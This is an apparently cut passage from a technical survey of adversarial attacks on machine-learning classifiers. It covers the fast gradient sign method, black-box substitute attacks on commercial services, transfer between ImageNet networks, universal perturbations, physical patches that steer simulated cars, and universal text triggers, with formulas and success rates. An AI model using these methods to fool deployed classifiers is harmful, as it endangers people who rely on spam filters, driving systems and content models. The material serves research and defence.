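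In a linear model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a weight wᵢ for each. A perturbation δ changes the score by:

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

If each pixel can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score the most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, so with n pixels and an average weight magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

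For example, suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and every weight for the class "cat" is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.03 (about 8/255). If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, each pixel adds 0.0003 to the "cat" score, and together they add 3.0. If the signs are random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The score typically moves up or down by only about 0.0003 × √10,000, or 0.03.

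Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount. But suppose the model had given "dog" a probability of 90% and "cat" 10%. Raising the cat score by 3.0 multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 20, which takes its probability to 69%, while raising the score by 0.03 takes it only to 10.3%.

The rise in the score is proportional to the number of pixels only if the weights stay the same size, and a model with more pixels may well have smaller weights. Smaller weights would not change the attacker's advantage over random noise, which in this example is a factor of √n, or 100. For a colour picture with 150,528 brightness values, it would be about 388.

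Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They therefore treated the loss as a linear function close to the original picture and applied the same reasoning, which gave them the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, y is the correct label, and "sign" replaces each number in the gradient with 1 or −1. The method moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs only one gradient, whereas the earlier method solved a new optimisation problem for each picture. In this form the attack is untargeted, but a targeted version lowers the loss for the attacker's label.

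On a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Both tests used a large budget of 0.25, or about 64/255, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Much smaller changes can be enough for photographs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, labelled "gibbon" after changes of about one brightness step.

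The linear argument could also explain transfer. A perturbation only has to be large enough and point in roughly the same direction as the victim model's gradient. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a direction that works against one should work against the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starting weights and combined their answers. The combined answer was wrong on 91.1% of the pictures when the perturbations were computed on the whole group, and on 87.9% when they were computed on just one member. The researchers also found that when a neural network and a simple linear model both mislabelled a picture, the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the network and a much less linear kind of model, the figure was only 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer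 but did not account for all of it.

### Copying the victim through its answers

In these experiments, the surrogate and the victim were trained on correctly labelled pictures of the same kind. An outsider might not have a large collection of labelled pictures or know how the victim works. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker could use the victim to label pictures for training the surrogate.

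Their attacker starts with a small set of pictures, asks the victim to label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. They called this surrogate a substitute. The attacker then makes a new picture from each existing one by taking a small step λ in the direction that most affects the substitute:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

F_y is the score that the substitute gives to the victim's label, y. The attacker asks the victim to label the new pictures, adds them to the collection, retrains the substitute, and repeats. The victim's answer is likely to change on these pictures, so they help the substitute learn the victim's boundaries. When the researchers chose new pictures by adding random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful. Finally, the attacker computes perturbations on the substitute with a white-box method and sends the altered pictures to the victim.

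The collection doubles in each round, so an attacker who starts with n pictures has used n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 pictures, that is 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The researchers also tested a version that expands only a random selection of the pictures in later rounds, which reduced the 6,400 queries to 2,000.

They first attacked MetaMind, a commercial service that trained neural networks on customers' data without revealing the networks' design. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a classifier that was about 95% accurate. They built one substitute from 150 other MNIST digits and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the pictures altered with the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered with the second. The second substitute was only 67% accurate, but its boundaries were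 similar enough to those of MetaMind's classifier for the perturbations to carry over.

They repeated the attack on digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them. The table shows the share of altered pictures that each classifier mislabelled when the substitute was a neural network and when it was a logistic regression, a simple linear model.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, linear substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, linear substitute |
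|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (reduced version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These success rates are very high for so few queries. However, the attack was untargeted, and its budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, was nearly five times the 16/255 common in later work on photographs. Both victim models also mislabelled about 8% of clean digits. Amazon's documentation showed that its classifier was a logistic regression, the kind of model to which the linear argument applies most directly. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts and reported the results to all three companies.

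The attacker had little influence over which mistake the victim made. As the perturbation budget increased, the MetaMind classifier labelled more and more digits as fours and eights, whatever they were originally.

The method also worked on colour pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, though less often. A victim model that the researchers trained themselves mislabelled 64% to 69% of the altered signs. Again, the substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness, as one with 60% accuracy did about as well as two with 71%.

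### Secrecy and hidden gradients

The substitute can be a different kind of model from the victim. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five techniques on MNIST, including neural networks, SVMs and decision trees. An SVM mislabelled 91.43% of the altered pictures computed on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree, which classifies a picture through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, mislabelled 87.42%. When all five models voted on the label, up to 44.14% of the altered pictures still fooled the majority.

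The neural network was the hardest to fool in that comparison. Between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered pictures fooled it, depending on the technique the surrogate used. Differences in perturbation size probably explain part of this range, because the perturbations computed on decision trees were less than a tenth the size of the others. In a separate test with a slightly larger budget, the researchers trained five neural networks, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the pictures that fooled one also fooled the other.

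A developer might also defend a model by making its gradients useless to an attacker, for example by training it so that tiny changes to a picture barely affect its scores. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, Papernot and colleagues found that this can protect a model against direct attack but leave it vulnerable to attacks transferred from another model. They trained one network on pictures with perturbations of 0.15, then attacked it with perturbations of 0.4. A direct attack with full access to the network succeeded 43.29% of the time, while an attack through a substitute model succeeded 71.25% of the time. Full access should not make an attack less successful, so the direct attack must have followed gradients that were a poor guide to the network's errors. The substitute had no such defence, and its gradients were more useful.

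Training on larger perturbations worked much better. A network trained with perturbations of 0.3 mislabelled only 1.31% of the pictures when the researchers attacked it with perturbations of the same size computed on a substitute model. When they increased the attack perturbations to 0.4, the network mislabelled 10.30%.

Larger models are harder to copy. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies could train a substitute for GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. But an attacker who wants to change one answer may not need to copy the whole model. In *Contract And Conquer* (2026), Chistyakova and Pautov train a small surrogate on the victim model's answers to about 300 pictures close to the one they want to alter. They attack the surrogate and try the result on the victim. If it fails, they add the victim's answer to the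 training data, search a smaller region, and repeat.

Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under certain assumptions, this method will produce an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. One assumption is that the surrogate can reproduce, with some confidence, all the victim's answers in the surrogate's training data. The guarantee can't apply to every victim, because no search can find an adversarial example where none exists. They also report that the method did better than earlier black-box attacks on ImageNet models.

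### Choosing the wrong answer

Attackers can often download models that other people have trained for a similar task, so they don't always have to copy the victim. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how well perturbations transfer between five public ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet that differ mainly in number of layers. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, so none of the successes come from mistakes the victim would have made anyway. For each photograph, they chose a target label with a very different meaning from the correct one.

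Untargeted perturbations computed on one network made another network mislabel between 61% and 95% of the pictures. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33%. The perturbations were fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness steps, whereas changing every value by the full 16/255 would give 16. When the change was only 1 or 2 steps, the perturbations still always fooled the network they were computed on, but fooled another network at most 16% of the time.

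The target label hardly ever carried over. The surrogate gave the target label to every altered picture, but the other networks did so at most 4% of the time. Allowing larger changes of about 31 steps raised this maximum only to 5%. The networks did share some untargeted mistakes. When two networks both mislabelled a picture computed on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, far more than chance with a thousand classes. "Jigsaw puzzle" was a particularly common wrong label.

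Liu and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. They therefore computed each perturbation on four networks together and kept the fifth as the victim. If pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, "cat", the attacker's problem is:

minimise −log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λd

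The weights α add up to one, and the researchers set each to a quarter. The distance d measures how much the picture has changed, and λ determines how much that change counts. In the experiments they set λ to zero and controlled the size of the change through the step length.

This loss depends on the average of the probabilities, so it doesn't force every surrogate to give the target label. If three surrogates give "cat" a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. In the experiments, each surrogate gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the pictures.

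The table shows how often the attacks fooled each victim. The ranges for a single surrogate cover the other four networks.

| Victim | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Target label, one surrogate | Target label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
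| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Using four surrogates made untargeted transfer almost certain, even with smaller changes of about 17 steps. It also made targeted transfer possible on a large scale for the first time. Targeted attacks on four surrogates used larger changes than those on one, about 31 steps compared with 23, but attacks on a single surrogate did no better when allowed changes that large.

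When the victim was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates had similar architectures, and the targeted attack succeeded 38% to 46% of the time. It succeeded only 11% of the time against GoogLeNet, which had no similar surrogate. This suggests that the attacker benefits from guessing the victim's architecture, although five networks are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

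The same uncertainty affects owners trying to judge how exposed their models are, since they can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest testing a model with some surrogates that resemble it and some that don't. They score resemblance from 0 to 1 by comparing how two networks respond internally to the same pictures, and propose cut-offs of about 0.55 for similar surrogates and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They report no experiments testing whether this method estimates the risk well.

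Liu and colleagues' measurements also don't support the linear argument that perturbations transfer because different networks learn almost the same linear function. If the networks did, their gradients should point in similar directions. On ImageNet the gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. These values are still larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

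When the researchers plotted the labels the networks gave to altered versions of one photograph, the boundaries of the region with the correct label lined up well across the networks. An untargeted perturbation only has to leave that region, which helps explain why it transfers. A targeted perturbation has to land in the region of the target label. For a perturbation computed on four surrogates, the victim's region for that label was in roughly the same place as theirs but much smaller. Later researchers have looked for more general explanations, such as features of the training data that different models all learn to use.

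The plots also suggest why one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method almost never produced the target label, even on the surrogate itself. These attacks can only move along a straight line from the original picture, and the researchers found at most 21 of the thousand labels even on a plane containing such a line.

### A commercial test

Liu and colleagues also sent the pictures they had computed on the public networks to Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling. They didn't know its training data or its models, and it used a different set of labels from ImageNet. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they did not query their victim to build a surrogate.

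Most of the untargeted pictures fooled the service. The targeted pictures were less reliable:

- Of the 100 computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the real subject, but only 2% received labels close to the target.
- Of the 100 computed on four networks, 76% received unrelated labels and 18% received labels close to the target.

In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of rose hips so that it would be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai's labels for it included "Buddha" and "temple". Clarifai had no exact label for many of the targets, so the researchers judged which labels were close enough. The 18% figure depends partly on how generous they were, but it is much higher than the 2% they found for a single surrogate using the same kind of judgement.

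By 2017, researchers had good reason to believe that keeping a model secret did little to stop attackers from making it give some wrong answer. An attacker could train a copy on the model's answers or use a public model instead. Making a secret model give one particular wrong answer was much harder, and Wang and colleagues still found this difference in their 2026 benchmark.

This gap doesn't protect a classifier with only two possible labels. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), such classifiers are common in computer security, and targeted and untargeted attacks on them are the same. For example, a spam filter that mislabels a spam email can only label it legitimate, so it lets the email through.

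## 2016 to 2019: one perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single set of changes that fools a model on most inputs. The attacker computes it once and can then add it to pictures that did not exist at the time. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each picture has to see every picture before the classifier does and repeat the calculation each time. If a universal perturbation also transfers, it works on models that the attacker has never inspected. The attacker can even give it to people who have no surrogate model and don't know how to compute a perturbation.

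### Adding up small corrections

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such perturbations exist for the main ImageNet networks of the time. They looked for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) for most pictures x

Here label(x) is the class that the network gives to x. Their method builds δ from a set of sample pictures:

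1. Start with δ = 0 and take the first picture.
2. If adding δ already changes the picture's label, go on to the next picture. If not, find the smallest extra change r that does, so that label(x + δ + r) ≠ label(x).
3. Add r to δ, then project the result back to the budget. If the budget is 10 brightness steps and a pixel's changes now add up to 13, the method cuts them back to 10.
4. Go through the pictures again until δ changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

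The method needs several passes because a correction for one picture can undo the effect on another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 sample pictures, with a budget of about 10/255, then tested it on 50,000 new pictures. The table shows the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose label changed. A picture that the network already got wrong counts only if its label changes, and a change to the right label counts too.

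| Surrogate | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
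| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Transfer worked best between networks with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, or CaffeNet and VGG-F, which both resemble AlexNet. It also depended on which network was used to compute the perturbation. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed at most 46.2% of the labels on any other network.

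In a separate test on CaffeNet, random noise changed 10% of the labels, while a universal perturbation of the same overall size changed 85%. The attacker doesn't need many sample pictures. A perturbation computed from 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new pictures.

The researchers explain this by the shape of a network's decision boundaries. For each picture, one direction is the shortest route across the nearest boundary. The researchers found that most of these directions are combinations of relatively few basic directions. If they were unrelated, no single perturbation could do much better than noise. A random combination of 100 basic directions changed nearly 38% of the labels, almost four times as many as ordinary noise.

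Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After VGG-F trained on pictures altered with ten of them, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7%. Another round of training did not help further.

The original attack was untargeted, so the attacker could not choose which labels the altered pictures received. Most ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels that emerged from the calculation.

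### Universal perturbations with a chosen label

Later versions let the attacker choose the label. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed a single perturbation that makes many ImageNet classifiers output "hen". Their only surrogate was a public version of CLIP, a type of model that gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. The attacker has to know the victim's list of labels but doesn't need its training data. In the ImageNet tests, the researchers took the sample pictures from a larger collection after removing all of the victims' classes from it.

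Suppose x is a sample picture of a dog, φ(x) is its embedding, and ψ(w) is the embedding of a description w. The attacker wants a perturbation that gives a high value to:

cos(φ(x + δ) − φ(x), ψ(hen) − ψ(dog))

The first difference is the direction in which the perturbation moves the picture's embedding, and the second is the direction from "dog" to "hen" in the text embeddings. The attack rewards perturbations that make these directions agree and penalises movement towards other labels. Using differences helps cancel quirks of the sample pictures, such as a blue tint. The researchers also randomly rotated, shifted and partly covered the pictures while calculating the perturbation, so that it would not depend on fine details of CLIP.

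The table shows how often classifiers output "hen". CleanSheet is an earlier universal attack that uses several small surrogates trained on the victim's dataset.

| Victim's architecture | CleanSheet | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| VGG | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| MobileNet | 65.2% | 85.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 52.4% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ViT | 24.7% | 63.4% |
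| Swin | 27.6% | 40.8% |
| Average | 52.9% | 69.7% |

ViT and Swin are transformers, which process images quite differently from the other networks. CleanSheet had no transformers among its surrogates and did badly on both. The CLIP encoder was a ViT, which may explain part of the newer attack's advantage on these two models, but the attack also did well on most of the other architectures.

These rates are far higher than most earlier results for targeted transfer, partly because the default budget was 32/255. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that halving the budget to 16/255 reduced the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. Ten volunteers who knew about adversarial attacks could see most of the perturbations at 32/255, although they described only 32.7% of the pictures as abnormal. The ImageNet results cover only one target, so other labels may be harder to reach. On CIFAR-10, five more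 targets each had an average success rate of at least 90%.

### Patches

A universal perturbation changes every pixel slightly, which is difficult for an attacker who can only put an object in front of a camera. That attacker can't alter the rest of the scene but can make the object look like anything at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change and altered only a small area. They computed a round sticker that makes classifiers answer "toaster" wherever it appears in the picture:

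choose p to maximise the average of log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l, rotated and scaled according to t. The average covers many pictures, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work against any background and from a range of distances and angles. Since no perturbation budget limits the patch, its strength depends mainly on how much of the picture it covers.

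To test transfer, the researchers computed a patch using four ImageNet networks and tried it on a fifth. At each of several patch sizes, they pasted it at random locations on 400 pictures. The patch worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster, but fooling the unseen network reliably required a much larger patch than an attacker would need to cause any error at all on a single picture with a known network. In that easier case, changing one pixel of a tiny CIFAR-10 picture is often enough.

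Brown and colleagues also printed a patch and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG-16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% probability without the patch and "toaster" with 99% probability with it. VGG-16 was one of the networks used to compute the patch, so this did not test transfer. When they tried the patch on another developer's phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, so the printer and camera may have weakened it too.

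"Adversarial Patch" suggests that patches work because ImageNet gives each picture only one correct label, even when the picture shows several objects. A network therefore learns to pick out the most noticeable object, and a patch can be more noticeable to the network than any real object.

A more recent study measured transfer between models that drive cars. These are not classifiers, as they use camera pictures to predict the path the car should take. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, used a simulator in which the car ahead of the victim displays patches on a screen to steer it onto a different route. They computed the patches on one version of a driving model called TCP and tested them on two variants of another version. Over four routes, the first variant followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The second did so on two routes and covered 89% and 79% of the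 others. (The paper's text mentions only full compliance, but its table includes the lower figures.)

The distance covered overstates the effect somewhat, because the attacker's route and the planned route are the same up to the first junction. The direction of steering is a better measure. When the attacker switched patches, the first variant's steering changed in the intended direction 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the route, and the second variant's did so 71% to 76% of the time. Chance would give about 50%. The attacker could also watch the victim and change the patch in response, so the patches did not have to transfer perfectly.

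All of these models use the same type of visual encoder, ResNet-34. They differ mainly in the later parts that turn its output into driving decisions. Cox and Bunzel expect attacks to transfer less well as models become less similar, so the result is weak evidence about cars with a different encoder.

### Triggers for text classifiers

An attacker can't change every word of a text slightly, because words are discrete. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for what they called a trigger, a few words that make a classifier give a chosen answer when they appear at the start of any text. Backdoor attacks also use triggers, but Wallace and colleagues attacked models that nobody had poisoned.

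The attacker wants the trigger that gives the lowest average loss for the target label over many texts. The search starts with a filler word such as "the", repeated to the desired length. If e is the embedding of one trigger word and g is the gradient of the average loss with respect to e, then replacing the word with another, whose embedding is e′, changes the loss by approximately:

(e′ − e) · g

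This is the same kind of linear estimate that the fast gradient sign method uses for pixels. The attacker calculates it for every word in the model's vocabulary, switches to a word with a low estimate, and repeats this for each position and for new batches of texts until the trigger stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded opinion words from their triggers, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would be too easy. A three-word trigger reduced the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different one reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on positive reviews fell further with longer triggers, to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

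The transfer test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers computed one-word triggers on two models, ESIM and DA, and tried them on a third, DA-ELMo, which shares DA's basic design but represents words differently. The table gives each model's accuracy without a trigger and its average accuracy with the five best triggers for each class.

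| Correct answer | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The triggers worked about as well on the unseen model as on DA. Some were negative words, which could arguably change the meaning of the second sentence, so not every changed answer is clearly a mistake. But an unrelated noun lowered accuracy on entailment just as much.

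All three models were trained on SNLI, and quirks of that dataset seem to be the main reason the triggers transferred. Some words appear much more often in SNLI sentences with one label than in sentences with the others, and models learn to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues found that the trigger words were strongly associated with the target label. They then picked three words using only these associations, without computing gradients, and each reduced DA's accuracy on entailment to below 4%. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need a surrogate model.

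Many of the triggers made no grammatical sense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect them. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already presented triggers that read naturally and still worked.

Later researchers asked whether a trigger found for one task would work on another. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, cite a study in which triggers computed on a pre-trained language model also misled models fine-tuned from it for other tasks. Their own experiments used Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text, such as whether a news story is about sport. For each of nine datasets, each with its own question, they used ten sample documents to find a short text that turned a correct "yes" into a "no" when added to a document. The added text could not mention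 the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. These texts changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

They then tried each text on the other eight datasets without adapting it. On average, a text changed 18% of the answers. In 51 of the 72 combinations of text and dataset, it changed fewer than 20%, but one text changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets. Every attack targeted Jev, so these experiments measured transfer between tasks, not between models. Even so, companies that use the same model for different purposes could be vulnerable to the same attack, which an attacker could find with access to only one of their products.

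## From 2017: explanations of why attacks carry between models

By 2017, researchers had shown many times that perturbations transfer between models, but they could only partly explain why. The linear argument was hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that different models' gradients on ImageNet were almost perpendicular. A better explanation would also have to account for failures to transfer, such as targeted perturbations that always fool the surrogate but almost never fool other models.

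### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for the effect of a transferred attack. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixel values, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by approximately:

δ · g

The attacker doesn't know g, so the best available choice is the δ that most raises the surrogate's loss. Suppose the budget ε limits the overall size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, and not the change to each pixel value. The attacker then takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

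δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Putting this δ into the first expression gives:

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

The rise in the victim's loss is the budget times the size of the victim's gradient times the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the one the attacker uses. An attacker with full access to the victim can use the victim's gradient, which makes the cosine 1, so the cosine is the share of the full-access effect that transfers.

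For example, with a budget of 0.5, a gradient size of 4 and a cosine of 0.2, a transferred attack raises the victim's loss by 0.4. An attack with full access would raise it by 2.0. If the victim had given "dog" a probability of 90%, the transferred attack would reduce it to about 60% and the full-access attack to about 12%. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would still answer "dog" after the transferred attack. To reach 50%, the transferred attack would need a budget of about 0.73, five times what an attacker with full access would need.

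The formula changes slightly when the budget limits each pixel value separately, but the reasoning is the same. For a targeted attack, the formula gives the decrease in the victim's loss for the chosen label, and the gradients of that loss are the ones that have to align.

The derivation also covers poisoning. Demontis and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the trained model to do badly on ordinary inputs. Here δ is the change to a planted example, and g measures how that change affects the trained victim's loss on a separate set of clean examples. Calculating g is harder because the planted example affects this loss through the victim's weights, as in the two-level problem. Once the attacker has the surrogate's version of g, the same formula gives the rise in the victim's loss.

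The size of the victim's gradient doesn't depend on the surrogate. Developers can reduce it with regularisation, which penalises large weights and so produces a simpler, smoother model. Demontis and colleagues also considered how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share.

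They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android apps and photographs of faces. For the main perturbation test, they trained a simple and a complex version of six kinds of classifier to distinguish eights from nines. They trained the victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. Complex victims were easier to fool than simple victims of the same kind, while simple surrogates generally produced perturbations that transferred better. This was true even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their data. Perturbations also transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned.

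Poison generally transferred best when the surrogate was about as complex as the victim, rather than as simple as possible. The variance of the surrogate's loss mattered less than alignment. In some cases, poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the victim itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss made it easier to find a good solution. The experiments were small, one with 500 training digits and the other with 300 faces, and the one on faces found no clear difference between simple and complex surrogates.

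The formula is more useful for comparing surrogates than for predicting success rates. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of at most 0.04 on ImageNet, so a single step along the surrogate's gradient should have at most about 4% of the effect of a step made with full access to the victim. Yet their untargeted perturbations fooled other networks on most pictures. One likely reason is that a large budget can raise an undefended network's loss far more than is needed to cause a mistake, so a small share of the effect is enough. Another is that most attacks take many steps, while the formula uses only the gradients at the original picture. An attacker also can't calculate the cosine for a secret model, because that requires the victim's gradient.

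### How many directions two models share

The gradient is the most effective direction for a small perturbation, but other directions may also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions lead from a picture to a wrong answer. The more of these directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

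Suppose the attacker needs to raise the loss by a certain amount, and α is that amount divided by the largest rise the budget allows. Under the linear approximation, the greatest number of perpendicular directions that each achieve the required rise is:

k = 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of pixel values

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the gradient has length 1, the squares of its components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, and each of these squares must be at least α². In the earlier example, full access could raise the loss by 2.0. If a rise of 0.4 is enough to fool the model, α is 0.2 and there are 25 suitable directions. If the attacker needs a rise of 1.0, there are only four. (The paper prints the ratio α upside down, which would make it greater than 1.)

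Tramèr and colleagues tried this on two networks trained on MNIST digits. They found an average of 44.28 directions per picture that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the victim. When they picked random perturbations from the space these directions span, 99% fooled the surrogate and 89% fooled the victim. The attack was allowed large changes, since the perturbations had an overall size of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 46 of 255 brightness steps.

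Two convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small local patterns, shared far fewer dimensions. The researchers found 15.18 directions on the surrogate and only 2.24 that transferred, although random perturbations from the space still fooled the victim 63% of the time. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to one pair of simple networks on one dataset. *PubDef* (2023) later examined 264 perturbed versions of each of three CIFAR-10 pictures and found some evidence of a low-dimensional space, but only among perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates.

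Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. In the direction of the attack, one undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the original picture on average, and a second undefended network's boundary was only 0.32 from that boundary. Adversarial training of the second network increased this gap to 0.63. A perturbation of size 5 goes well past both boundaries. These distances fit Szegedy and colleagues' finding that modestly enlarging a perturbation makes it transfer much more often.

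An attacker can sometimes find a shared direction without a surrogate. In a test on threes and sevens, the researchers subtracted the average picture of one digit from the average picture of the other and moved each test picture along this difference, towards the wrong digit. With an overall change of 4, a linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network still got 76% right. Like the trigger words that Wallace and colleagues picked by counting, this attack exploits a pattern in the data that many models learn.

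The same paper includes a case where transfer fails. The researchers started with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. Perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every picture so that their values had the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes. The quadratic model could use the product of the two pixels to identify the digit, but the linear model couldn't. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer transferred to the other. Two accurate models can therefore both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness, at least on data designed to separate them.

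### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these shared weaknesses come from patterns in the training data that really do help with classification. They defined a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

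average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture agrees with the right label by 0.3 on average. An attacker who can shift it by 0.5 can make it point to the wrong label by 0.2. This feature is useful but fragile. The shape of a dog's ears may be just as useful, but a small perturbation can't turn them into a cat's. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that improves accuracy, whether or not a person could see it.

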